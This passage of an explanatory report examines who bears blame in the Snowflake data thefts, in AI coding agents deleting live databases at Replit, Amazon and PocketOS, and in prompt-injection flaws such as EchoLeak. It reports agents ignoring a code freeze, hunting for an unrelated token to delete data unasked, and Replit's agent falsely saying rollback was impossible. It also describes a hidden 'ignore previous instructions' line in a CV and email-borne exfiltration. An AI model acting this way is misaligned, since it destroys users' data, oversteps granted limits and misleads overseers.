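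Mandiant found that the accounts had no MFA and that their owners had not changed the passwords after the malware stole them. The oldest infection dated from November 2020. The owners had also not limited logins to known networks, so a password worked from anywhere. About four-fifths of the accounts the thieves used had passwords that were already circulating among criminals.

The figure of 165 was first a count of organisations at risk, but the criminal case has since supported it. In August 2026 Connor Moucka, a 26-year-old Canadian, pleaded guilty to computer fraud and to conspiring to hack and extort more than 165 organisations (Krebs on Security, 2026). An official quoted in the Justice Department's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty* put the number of companies hacked at over 150.

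### Why so many accounts had no second check

Snowflake offered MFA, but each user had to sign up for it, and administrators had no single setting to require it for everyone. The usual workaround was to have staff sign in through the company's own login system, which could require a second factor before passing them on to Snowflake. Administrators who did this also had to remove the old Snowflake passwords, which otherwise still worked.

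Programs were a further problem because they cannot approve a login on a phone. Snowflake offered safer ways for programs to log in, but a password was the easiest to set up, and accounts made for programs tend to remain after the people who made them have left.

Under Snowflake's version of the shared responsibility model, customers had to make sure that their users turned on MFA, but Snowflake had not given them a setting to require it.

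The thieves also got into a demonstration account that had belonged to a former Snowflake employee and had no MFA. Snowflake said the account held no sensitive data, but its own staff had made a mistake similar to those made by Microsoft's and Google's staff in the Power Apps and Gemini cases.

### Whom the companies named

The first customers to confirm a theft directed attention to an outside provider but did not name Snowflake. Live Nation, which owns Ticketmaster, told investors in May 2024 about unauthorised activity in a third-party cloud database. Santander mentioned a database hosted by a third-party provider. In July AT&T said that someone had downloaded its data from a third-party cloud platform.

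Snowflake responded in early June in a joint statement with Mandiant and the security company CrowdStrike. The companies said they had found no evidence that a vulnerability, misconfiguration or breach of Snowflake's platform had caused the thefts, and described a campaign against users who logged in with only a password. Hudson Rock, a security firm, had reported a hacker's claim that he got in through a Snowflake employee's account. It took the report down after receiving a letter from Snowflake's lawyers.

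The specialist press mostly accepted Snowflake's account. Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree* described the victims as organisations that had not paid proper attention to securing their credentials. But the event still became known by Snowflake's name. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Unpacking the 2024 Snowflake Data Breach* uses it in the title, although the article explains that the thieves used customers' stolen logins. Reporters had named Verizon in 2017 because the leaked records were Verizon's, but in 2024 there were 165 victims, and Snowflake was the one name that connected them.

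There is good evidence for Snowflake's statement. Snowflake was working with Mandiant at the time, which calls for some caution, but Mandiant's owner, Google, sells a competing product and had no obvious reason to protect a rival. Moucka's guilty plea two years later also describes stolen logins. But the statement only explains how the thieves got in, not whether a password should have been enough.

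### When Snowflake began to require MFA

Snowflake changed its rules within months, then took about two years to apply them to everyone.

| When | What Snowflake did or planned | Whom it covered |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Let administrators require MFA for a whole account | Customers whose administrators turned it on |
| October 2024 | Required MFA by default for people who log in with passwords | Newly created accounts |
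| December 2024 | Announced an end to password-only logins by November 2025 | All customers, in stages |
| September 2025 to January 2026 (revised plan) | Require MFA from people who use its web page with a password | Existing accounts too |
| August to October 2026 (revised plan) | End password-only logins altogether | All users, including programs |

Around the end of 2024, Snowflake also began searching criminals' collections of stolen passwords for those of its users and disabling any it found. If it had started a year earlier, it would probably have disabled many of the passwords that Mandiant traced before attackers tried them.

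Amazon took more than five years after its first warning emails about public buckets to introduce a safe default. Snowflake was much faster for new accounts, and unlike Amazon it also set a date for existing ones. One likely reason is that mandatory multi-factor authentication annoys people but rarely breaks anything, while closing a public bucket can take down a website. Snowflake's plan moved more slowly for programs that log in, because changing how they do so can break them.

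### Could Snowflake have required it earlier?

The case against the customers is strong. MFA was standard advice long before 2024, and a company that loads hundreds of millions of people's records into one place has good reason to follow it. The customers could also have changed old passwords or limited logins to their offices' networks without Snowflake's help. Many of the victims were large companies with security departments, and most of Snowflake's nearly 10,000 customers were not among the 165.

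That last point is weaker than it looks, because the 165 are only the organisations that thieves reached. More customers, possibly many more, must have had password-only accounts, since the thieves also needed a password to get in. Snowflake could have counted these accounts at any time but has not published the figure, just as Microsoft never published the share of Power Apps owners who left their data feeds open.

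Snowflake could also say that it was following the industry, since the large cloud providers did not generally require MFA in early 2024 either. GitHub had begun to require it in 2023. Amazon began in May 2024 with the most powerful users of some accounts, Microsoft began in October with its administrators' web pages, and Google announced in November that it would follow. Snowflake was not unusually lax in leaving the choice to customers, although a company storing other companies' most valuable data might reasonably have required MFA before the large cloud providers did.

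Snowflake's failure to let administrators require MFA for all users is harder to excuse. Leaving MFA optional respects customers' judgment, but until July 2024 an administrator who had decided that everyone should use it could not enforce that decision in Snowflake's settings. Snowflake added the option about six weeks after the thefts became public, so it cannot have been very difficult to build.

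American courts may give this argument less weight than it seems to deserve. Under the federal rules of evidence, a plaintiff generally cannot use a later safety improvement to prove that the defendant had been negligent, because companies might otherwise leave hazards unfixed to avoid implying fault. If the defendant denies that the precaution was feasible, the plaintiff may use the improvement to show that it was. A jury may therefore hear little about who changed the product.

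On balance, the customers failed at a basic duty, and Snowflake made that failure easy and did nothing to reveal it. Both could have stopped the thefts, but Snowflake could have done so for all 165 organisations at once.

### One campaign or 165 break-ins

Within weeks, consumers sued Snowflake, the company that had collected their data, or both, in federal courts across the country. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, a group of federal judges, decides whether one judge should handle all such cases up to trial.

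Snowflake opposed combining the cases. It argued that these were separate breaches of separate customers, each with its own stolen logins, so the differences between the cases would outweigh what they had in common. AT&T, the lender LendingTree and the department store Neiman Marcus wanted the cases combined. The car-parts chain Advance Auto Parts sided with Snowflake, but for a different reason, which was that the cases against it were already gathering in North Carolina.

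The companies' positions fit their interests. Treating the breaches as 165 separate break-ins puts the blame on 165 careless customers, while treating them as one campaign draws attention to Snowflake, which all the victims used.

The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation chose the second view in its *Transfer Order* of 4 October 2024 and sent the cases to Chief Judge Brian Morris in Montana, where Snowflake has its principal executive office. The panel noted that most plaintiffs blamed Snowflake's MFA policies, and that there were "unresolved questions on the parameters" of its shared responsibility model and on how Snowflake had put it into practice. By 21 October the litigation included 108 cases, according to the US District Court for the District of Montana's *Order Regarding Initial Case Management Conference* (2024).

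The plaintiffs instead read the "shared responsibility" model as an admission that Snowflake was jointly responsible with its customers for protecting the data. There is some basis for this, since consumers never agreed to the division of tasks and cannot see who is responsible for what. The panel decided only that one judge should look into the question, not which reading was right.

### What the judge decided in October 2025

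A year later Judge Morris ruled on several requests to end the cases early, and Snowflake lost most of them. Mealey's lists three orders, which dealt with consumers, financial institutions, and families from the Los Angeles school district.

The judge in the consumers' case found that they had shown standing, meaning an injury real enough to sue over, according to Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Fails to Defeat Consumer Class Action Over Data Breach* (2025). Data breach cases often fail on this question. MLex's *US data breach lawsuits against Snowflake, Ticketmaster move forward* (2025) reports that claims under Montana and Massachusetts consumer protection laws and California's privacy law also survived.

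The school families' claims matter because pupils and most parents do not choose where their school district keeps its files. The judge let the families' negligence and consumer protection claims against Snowflake go ahead, and the financial institutions' case also largely survived, according to Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025).

Ticketmaster and LendingTree must also answer the claims (Grande, 2025, *Snowflake, Clients Can't Escape MDL Over Cloud Data Breach*). LendingTree's terms of use sent each consumer's complaint to private arbitration. Judge Morris refused to enforce that clause because LendingTree had not given the plaintiffs sufficient notice of it (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *LendingTree Barred From Arbitrating Snowflake Data Breach Claims*), so it did not move the loss onto consumers.

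The most important claim against Snowflake is negligence. Snowflake argued that it had no duty to protect against the thefts, and its investors said in a later complaint that the court rejected this argument. The investors were suing Snowflake, but their account fits the court's decision to let the negligence claim go forward, which requires at least a plausible duty. The negligence claims against Amazon over the Capital One theft got equally far in 2020.

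### What a supplier owes its customers' customers

Two other courts have considered the same question about suppliers of software for sending large files. Accellion, a California company, sold such software to government agencies, hospitals and businesses. Intruders exploited flaws in it around the end of 2020, and people whose data had passed through it sued Accellion.

Judge Edward Davila dismissed nine of their eleven claims in January 2024 but kept negligence alive, and in October 2024 he refused for a second time to throw it out (Bloomberg Law's *Accellion Loses Bid to Toss Negligence Claim in Data Breach Suit* (2024)). Accellion argued that it had no "special relationship" with these people, which California law required before it could owe them a duty. Inside Class Actions, a legal blog, sets out the four factors that the judge considered:

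- **Dependence.** The plaintiffs relied on Accellion to keep their data safe and could "not have protected themselves through their own vigilance".
- **Control.** Accellion had control over the program.
- **A limited group.** The duty would cover only people whose data went through the program. It did not matter that their exact identities might be hard to establish.
- **Benefit.** Accellion made money by supplying the program.

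The second case concerned MOVEit, a similar program from Progress Software. In 2023 a criminal gang used a flaw in it to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations. Many of the people affected had never heard of Progress, because their pension fund or insurer used the program or hired a contractor that did. In July 2025 Judge Allison Burroughs, in Massachusetts, likewise allowed negligence claims against Progress to proceed, despite its indirect connection to the people affected.

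Snowflake's situation matches Accellion's on three of the four factors. Someone who buys a concert ticket cannot check how Ticketmaster logs in to its database. The duty would cover only people whose records Snowflake's customers had stored, though that is more than 500 million people. Snowflake was paid to store the data.

The cases differ on control. Accellion and Progress had shipped flawed programs, and no customer could have repaired the code. Snowflake had no such flaw, and every victim could have protected its own account. Snowflake has a good defence if control means control over a particular account. It looks much more like Accellion if control means control over how the login works and which protections a customer can require. The second meaning seems closer to what happened, at least until July 2024, when administrators got a setting to require multi-factor authentication. But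 Judge Davila was applying California law, and the Montana cases involve the laws of several states, so his four factors are a guide at most.

This makes Snowflake the better test of the shared responsibility model. A court could find Accellion and Progress negligent without contradicting the model, because every version of it makes the supplier responsible for flaws in its own software. A ruling against Snowflake would mean that a provider can be responsible to consumers for a task it had assigned to its customer.

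### Who has paid so far

The settlement money has come from Snowflake's customers. Advance Auto Parts agreed to pay $10 million and Neiman Marcus $3.5 million. Judge Morris approved both settlements on 23 October 2025, days before he ruled against Snowflake (Bloomberg Law's *Advance Auto, Neiman Marcus Settle Snowflake Data Breach Suits* (2025)).

Advance had used Snowflake to store records on its employees and job applicants, including Social Security and driver's licence numbers. The US District Court for the District of Montana's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2025) puts the number of people covered at about 2.3 million. Before the lawyers took a third, the settlement came to a little over $4 each, about twice the figure at Capital One. Nobody objected to the settlement, and the judge gave Advance credit for changes to its security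 practices.

In December 2025 the Advance plaintiffs gave up their claims against Snowflake as well. They and Snowflake jointly asked for the dismissal, and the US District Court for the District of Montana's *Order Granting Joint Motion to Dismiss Claims by Advance Auto Plaintiffs* (2025) bars them from suing Snowflake over the theft again. The order mentions no payment by Snowflake. The Neiman Marcus plaintiffs did the same that day, according to the court's page on the litigation. In the Capital One case, too, the customer's settlement had ended the claims against the provider. This pattern benefits a provider whether or not it was at fault, because the customer usually has more reason to settle. The plaintiffs may be the customer's own staff or shoppers, and the customer's failure is easier to explain to a jury.

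Only $28 million of AT&T's $177 million settlement is for the Snowflake theft, though reports often give the full amount. In that theft, Moucka and others took records of which numbers AT&T's customers had called and texted, mostly between May and October 2022, but not the content of the calls and texts. The other $149 million is for an unrelated breach that AT&T announced in March 2024, which involved Social Security numbers and other data from 2019. The judicial panel had refused to combine the two breaches in one court because they were different events, but AT&T settled them together in Texas.

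The $28 million comes to less than 30 cents for each of the more than 100 million customers affected. Advance paid far more per person for far fewer people, probably because a stolen Social Security number is useful for fraud, while the harm from a stolen list of phone calls is harder to price. Call records can still harm people by revealing an affair or contact with a doctor or lawyer. The law puts a low value on harm that causes no direct financial loss, as with the diplomats' emails that spies read in 2023.

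There seems to be no public record of a regulator penalising Snowflake. So far the consequences for the company have been legal fees, a damaged reputation and work on its product.

### The investors' version, and the case now

On 22 May 2026 a shareholder sued Snowflake and some of its executives in California, claiming that they misled people who bought shares between May 2023 and June 2024. The suit focuses on the customers' security, whereas complaints after a data breach usually claim that a company hid its own poor security. According to the complaint, Snowflake told investors that customers were responsible for their own security, but did not say that major customers could not manage it or that Snowflake's own systems hindered MFA.

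The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about lawsuits against company directors, was sceptical of the suit. It noted that the suit came almost three years after the period began, that the security claims follow a long list of unrelated grievances about discounts and competition, and that even by the complaint's account the weaknesses were largely on the customers' side. These are good reasons to doubt that the suit will succeed, but the idea behind it may last longer. If a provider tells investors that security is its customers' job, and has reason to know that many of them are not doing it, then the shared responsibility model describes a risk to the provider's business as well as a division of work.

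The main litigation against Snowflake, Ticketmaster and others continues. The two sides are exchanging evidence, and no court has yet decided who was at fault. Judge Morris has ordered Ticketmaster to hand over material on its investigation of the theft and on its cybersecurity spending, and fined it $5,000 for how it had handled the plaintiffs' requests (Law360's *Ticketmaster Can't Shield Breach Probe In Snowflake MDL*). Those documents may show whether anyone at Ticketmaster had considered MFA for its Snowflake account and why it was not in use. That would help divide the blame between the two companies more than any general argument.

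Moucka was due to be sentenced on 27 October 2026 and faced more than 30 years in prison, according to SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Hacker Pleads Guilty in US Court*.

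## AI coding agents that deleted live systems, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, several companies lost live systems with no outsider involved, unlike in the Snowflake thefts. Their staff had given a task to an AI coding agent, which deleted a database or a running service while carrying it out. The companies then disagreed about whether this was a familiar mistake in managing access or something the old explanations did not cover.

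### How a coding agent gets its permissions

A coding agent combines a foundation model, a large AI model that many products build on, with a program that runs the commands the model writes. When a developer types a request, the tool maker's program adds written instructions and sends everything to the model. The model outputs a command, and the program runs it and returns the result. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is finished.

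The agent often runs on the developer's computer, under the developer's login. Amazon warns in *Privacy and security* for its coding agent, Kiro, that the agent may access local files, AWS credentials stored on the machine and other sensitive configuration files. If a shop's developer keeps an access key for the order files on a laptop, an agent running there can probably use the key too, although nobody decided to give it access.

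Permissions determine what the agent can reach, and a separate approval setting determines whether it must ask before acting. An action has to pass both, according to Microsoft's documentation for one of its agents. Constant approvals are tedious, so tool makers let developers switch off some or all of them. Cursor, a popular coding tool, has a mode that runs trusted actions without approval. Another mode, "Run Everything", is for people who "accept the risk and want zero prompts", according to a copy of Cursor's documentation published by Tech Dev Notes (2026).

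A list of trusted commands can allow more than its owner expects. Kiro's documentation describes a list that checks only how a command begins. A developer who trusts everything starting with "npm", a common tool for installing code, therefore also trusts an "npm" line that goes on to delete a folder. Amazon gives users "full responsibility" for the patterns they trust. Kiro's *Capability-based permissions* describes a newer system that lets users forbid a whole class of actions with one rule.

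Even a developer who knows exactly what an agent can reach does not know what it will do. An ordinary script is a list of commands that somebody wrote and could have checked. An agent gets a goal, such as making the test version of a site work again, and the model writes each command based on the files and error messages it has read so far. The same request can produce different commands on different days. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of the hosting company Railway writes that an agent works from an interpretation of its task, and "that interpretation can drift" (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

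Developers often give agents rules, such as never touching the live database. The model receives these rules as more text, which makes a forbidden command less likely but does not block it. An agent that lacks permission to delete a database cannot delete it, whatever the model writes.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit lets people build apps by describing them to an AI agent, and it also hosts the apps and supplies their databases. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing it in July 2025. He had ordered a "code and action freeze", meaning the agent should change nothing. Fortune (2025), citing Lemkin's posts, reported that the agent still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

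SaaStr counted eleven warnings in capital letters that the agent had ignored, and said the agent "panicked" when its database queries came back empty. A better explanation is that the freeze existed only as an instruction to the model, so the agent could still change the live data.

The larger problem was that Replit used one database for both the version under development and the version that customers used. Developers normally give each version its own database so that a failed experiment does no damage. SaaStr asked, "Our fault?", and answered that it had never imagined the two would share a database. A customer who chose Replit to avoid setting up databases had little reason to check.

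Replit accepted the blame almost at once. On 20 July its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said of the deletion, "Unacceptable and should never be possible," and promised a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. The refund is the only payment on public record, and no regulator seems to have acted. The contract had little effect because Replit did not try to hold Lemkin to it.

Accounts differ on who got the data back. Fortune reported that Lemkin recovered it manually. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog, credits Replit. Both could be partly right if Lemkin used Replit's tools to undo the deletion. The agent had wrongly told Lemkin that this was impossible, and The Stack, a technology news site, noted that, according to Replit's documentation, a rollback included database changes. The Stack had little sympathy for Lemkin, who could have read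 the documentation. But Replit had made the agent the main way to use its product, so a customer who asks it how to undo a loss and believes the answer is not being especially careless.

Masad announced that over that weekend Replit had begun separating development and live databases. The change gave developers a separate database by default and was at first a trial version, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Replit confirmed in its announcement, which PulseAugur quotes, that apps had used a single database "until now". Replit also launched Plan Mode, in which a user can discuss an app with the agent without the agent changing any code. This gave customers a code freeze that did not depend on the model following an instruction.

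Replit began its main repair within days, whereas Amazon took years to make S3's safe settings the default. Replit was a younger company and had fewer long-standing customers whose systems might break. It also had nobody else to blame, since it supplied the agent, the database and the hosting. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists Replit as both the developer and the deployer (the organisation that puts an AI system to use) and Lemkin among those harmed.

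### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

In the next dispute, Amazon's engineers were using the company's own agent, Kiro, on its own cloud. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that AWS engineers had let Kiro change a customer-facing system in mid-December. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* includes both this account and Amazon's replies.

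In what GeekWire called an unusual public rebuttal, Amazon wrote that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than it should have had. The failure affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in a single region, according to Amazon. The company told The Decoder that the region was in mainland China, and said it had received no customer inquiries about the failure.

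The two accounts overlap more than the tone of Amazon's rebuttal suggests. Amazon agreed that the engineer's permissions were too wide and that an AI tool had been in use, though it called the tool's involvement a coincidence. It called the interruption brief but did not say how long it lasted, and its rebuttal did not address the report that Kiro had deleted the environment. They disagreed most about a second outage, which the newspaper linked to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon first told the newspaper that this incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

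Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action unless the user changes the settings. Its documentation supports only part of this. Kiro's *Autopilot*, updated in May 2026, describes a default mode that can edit code and run commands "without asking for approval at each step". According to Kiro's security pages, commands still need approval unless the user has marked them as trusted, but changes to most files do not. These pages date from months after the outage, and the settings may have been different in December.

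Knowing whether the engineer saw and approved the deletion command would settle most of the argument. If so, "user error" is a fair description. If the engineer had told Kiro beforehand to run such commands without asking, the error was trusting the agent too much, which is hard to separate from what the agent then did. Amazon has not said which happened. A senior AWS employee told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that nobody reviewed the command.

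No regulator is known to have taken an interest, and there is no sign that anyone paid compensation. Amazon introduced staff training and mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to live systems. According to the newspaper, the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, and AWS had treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer, with the same permissions. The Stack reported that Amazon did not say whether the new review also covered access by AI agents.

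Amazon used the phrase "user error" again a month later, when its shopping site failed several times in a week. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the *Financial Times* and CNBC, reports that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting where it was discussed. Amazon replied that only one incident involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed bad advice the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. "User error" fits this case better than the December one, because a person read the advice and acted on it. But Amazon also said its systems had allowed the error "to have broader impact than it should have" (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*), which amounts to admitting a design weakness as well as a user's mistake.

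### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss of its live database on Friday 24 April 2026 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. PocketOS was using Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and kept its data at Railway.

1. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it met a credential that did not match.
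2. It set out to solve this by deleting a Railway volume, the equivalent of a disk. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses.
4. It sent one request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the live database and its backups.

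The deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane publicly blamed Cursor and Railway, and thought Railway's failures were arguably worse because they affected all its customers. Railway's chief executive told Crane that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway was able to recover it because it keeps separate copies away from its main systems in case of disaster. Crane had confirmed the recovery by 27 April, Tom's Hardware reported.

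Four parties had a hand in the loss:

| Party | Its part in the deletion | What it did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, the customer | Kept a powerful token in a file that the agent could read, with no recent backup elsewhere | Restored the old backup and rebuilt bookings by hand |
| Cursor, the tool maker | Supplied the agent that found the token and sent the request | By June 2026, offered a mode that checks riskier actions before they run |
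| Anthropic, the model provider | Supplied the model that wrote the commands | No change that Crane or Railway described |
| Railway, the host | Issued a token with full access, and deleted live data and backups at once | Recovered the data and delayed all deletions by 48 hours |

Cursor's mode may not have been a response to PocketOS, but Railway's changes clearly were. Before the incident, Railway's website kept deleted volumes for 48 hours in case customers changed their minds, but its API deleted them immediately. Railway has since applied the delay to the API and to backups.

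Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that "every token is effectively root", or able to do anything. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also offers tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and that this one covered the whole account. He conceded that "the flow didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Both are partly right. The narrower tokens limit where a program can act, but Abdelwahab did not describe an ordinary token that could only manage web addresses. Even if PocketOS had chosen carefully, a token for the live site's addresses might therefore have allowed someone to delete the live database. PocketOS has a stronger excuse than the owners of open buckets had, because it could not see from the screen what it was granting.

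Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to the live system. By Crane's account, nobody made that decision. The agent was working in the test environment and reached the live system through a stray token. PocketOS could still have kept the token off the machine and stored a recent backup with another company. The AI Incident Database lists PocketOS as the deployer, the role that corresponds to the cloud customer.

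Cursor's share of the blame is harder to judge. Crane quotes its documentation as promising guardrails that can stop commands that could destroy live systems, and says a Cursor employee admitted in December 2025 that one such guardrail had a critical bug. But Crane does not say which approval mode PocketOS was using. If somebody had switched approvals off, PocketOS is much more responsible.

The agent's "confession" should count for little here. When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and that it had broken every principle it was given. A model writes such an answer after the event, so the answer may not describe what produced the command. The confession also overstates how many rules the agent broke. The Cursor rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a program for tracking changes to code, and does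 not cover a hosting company's disks. But PocketOS also had a rule against guessing, which does seem to cover what happened.

Anthropic received the least attention, though its model wrote the request. Crane put off discussing the model's share of responsibility until a later article. He also said that PocketOS had contacted lawyers, but there seems to be no public record of a lawsuit or penalty against any of the four. The rental firms did much of the repair work, though they had probably never chosen Cursor, Anthropic or Railway.

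### Were these ordinary permission errors?

Amazon said of the December outage that "the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action". That argument has considerable merit, and it also applies to Replit and PocketOS. In all three cases, narrower permissions would have prevented the loss, whatever the model wrote. Replit's agent could not have deleted live records if it had only had access to a separate test database, and a token limited to managing web addresses could not have deleted PocketOS's disk. The companies seem to have agreed in practice, because the fixes they announced dealt with access, review and undoing deletions, not the model. Crane reached the same view after written rules failed, and argued that the token system and the API must enforce the limits.

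The argument also appeals to anyone who manages engineers. If a company accepts "the AI did it" as an explanation, it can leave its access controls unchanged and wait for a better model.

But wide permissions are normal, and they usually do no harm when people hold them. Cloud permissions are hard to get right, as Verizon's breach report acknowledged, so companies give staff more than they need and rely on their judgement. An engineer who finds a mismatched password in a test system does not usually search unrelated files for a key and use it to delete a disk. If one did, the employer would not blame a badly configured role. The excess permissions became dangerous when an agent used them in ways that nobody had predicted.

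Nobody chose the harmful act in these deletions. By contrast, a thief chose to copy Capital One's files, and the person who opened a bucket to the public at least chose that setting. Crane did not ask for a deletion, and Railway carried out what looked like a valid request. Cursor and Anthropic had built a system that could write such a command, but they did not set the task. Calling this "user error" blames the only party that gave an instruction, and in the Replit case the instruction was to change nothing.

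Gizmodo put the point against Amazon more simply, saying that a person could have made the same error but an AI agent did. That is true, but one outage cannot show that agents make such errors more often than people. Amazon said it had seen no evidence of a higher error rate, and published no figures. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker, but Cyera sells security products, and a count of failures doesn't show how often agents fail without the number of tasks that went well. Laboratory tests of how often agents overstep their instructions are better evidence.

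Calling these incidents permission errors is sound advice about prevention, but it does not settle who was at fault for the permissions. At Replit it was the tool maker, because customers had no option to use a separate database. At Amazon it was partly the engineer and partly whoever let an agent inherit an engineer's access without a second approval. At PocketOS the host had designed the token, and the customer could not see how much access it gave. A fair rule would hold users responsible for access they knowingly gave an agent, and providers responsible for access they did not warn users about.

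Under that rule, some cases are user error. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, let Claude Code update a website from a new laptop. Because of a setup mistake on the laptop, the agent could not tell the live system from duplicates it was meant to delete, and it destroyed the network, the services and a database with years of course data. AWS support helped to restore it. Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it carry out the changes from start to finish. Nolan notes that Claude Code has settings Grigorev could have used to make it ask first.

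In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database after mistaking it for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds (TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*). An agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished television season weeks before release (Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*).

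After a year of such stories, a developer who gives an agent unlimited access to the only copy of something has a weaker excuse than Lemkin had. But tool makers and hosts have had the same warning. Agents confused live systems with test systems or duplicates at PocketOS, on Grigorev's laptop and in the July case. A mistake that recurs among unrelated customers is a reason to change the product, as it was with Power Apps. Hosts are well placed to do this, because a delay like Railway's works the same way whether an agent or an engineer sends the command by mistake. The delay doesn't protect files on a developer's own laptop, or help when an agent breaks into another company's systems, as some did during tests in 2026.

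## Prompt injection and the dispute over whose defect it is

No outsider took part in the deletions at Replit, Amazon and PocketOS. But an AI system that acts on the text it reads can act on an outsider's text, if the outsider can put it where the system will read it. Security specialists call this prompt injection. The term dates from 2022, and people still disagree about whether the defect lies in the model, in the product around it or in how the customer set the product up.

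### How a stranger's text becomes an instruction

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the harmless example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. The recruiter's program sends the model an instruction to assess whether a CV meets the job's requirements, followed by the CV. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter does not see the line, but the model receives it and may approve the candidate.

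This can happen because a model writes its answer by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text so far, including both the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV. Developers can label the CV as data, train the model to favour its owner's instructions, or screen documents for suspicious wording. These measures make an injection less likely to work, but the model still has no separate channel for instructions, and a candidate can reword the hidden line in endless ways.

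SQL injection is an older problem that looks similar. A carelessly built website pastes whatever a visitor types into a database command, so a visitor can type a command of their own. Developers can now prevent this completely by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C thinks nobody may ever find an equivalent for models, and calls the comparison between SQL injection and prompt injection dangerous.

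A developer who leaves out a complete and well-known remedy for a vulnerability is plainly at fault, but a prompt injection attack may still succeed against a developer who has taken every available precaution.

### EchoLeak, which Microsoft fixed on its own servers

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email and files. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft that they could steal data through Copilot by sending an employee an email. When the employee later asked a question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents, and hidden instructions in the email could make Copilot send details from the documents to the attacker. The employee did not have to click on anything. Aim called the attack EchoLeak.

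*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates Microsoft's first repairs to April and the full fix to May. On 11 June 2025 Microsoft published an advisory on the flaw and its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, CVE-2025-32711. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft rated the flaw critical and told customers they did not need to do anything. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives the severity score as 9.3 out of 10.

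Microsoft thereby treated the behaviour as a defect in its product. It could have argued that the product was not at fault, since Copilot had read only what the employee was allowed to read and the employer had chosen to use it. Microsoft had at first taken that position on the Power Apps leaks, but those customers had left a setting off, whereas EchoLeak did not depend on any customer's mistake. Microsoft also ran the whole Copilot service, so it could protect all its customers at once.

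The repair was narrower than "fixed" suggests. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that strip certain links and images from incoming messages, and a reported option to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. These changes close particular routes, but they do not let the model tell an employee's request from a stranger's email. That July, Microsoft (2025) described several layers of defence, one of which blocks "known data exfiltration methods", so a new method might still get through.

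Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection stealing data from an AI system in commercial use. Researchers carried out the attack, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone else had used the method. Customers could hardly check this, because a successful theft would have looked like a broken image at most. They depended on Microsoft's word, as the victims of the stolen signing key had in 2023. There seems to be no public record of a penalty or a payment, which is unsurprising without a known victim.

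### The protocol that Anthropic declined to change

In April 2026 Anthropic faced a similar complaint about the Model Context Protocol, its standard for connecting AI models to other software, and responded differently. Anthropic publishes the protocol along with free software kits, which developers at other companies build into their own products. Many of the connected tools run on the same computer as the AI application, which starts them by running a command from its settings. The kits run whatever command the settings contain.

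OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes this as a flaw at the core of the protocol. If a product lets an outsider influence those settings, the outsider can run commands on the computer and reach its files, keys and chat histories. OX, a security company, said it had done this on six live services. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* quotes OX as saying they belonged to "real companies with real paying customers". In most of the products OX listed, the way in was a web page or a settings file. In Windsurf, a coding tool, a prompt injection was enough, without the developer clicking on anything.

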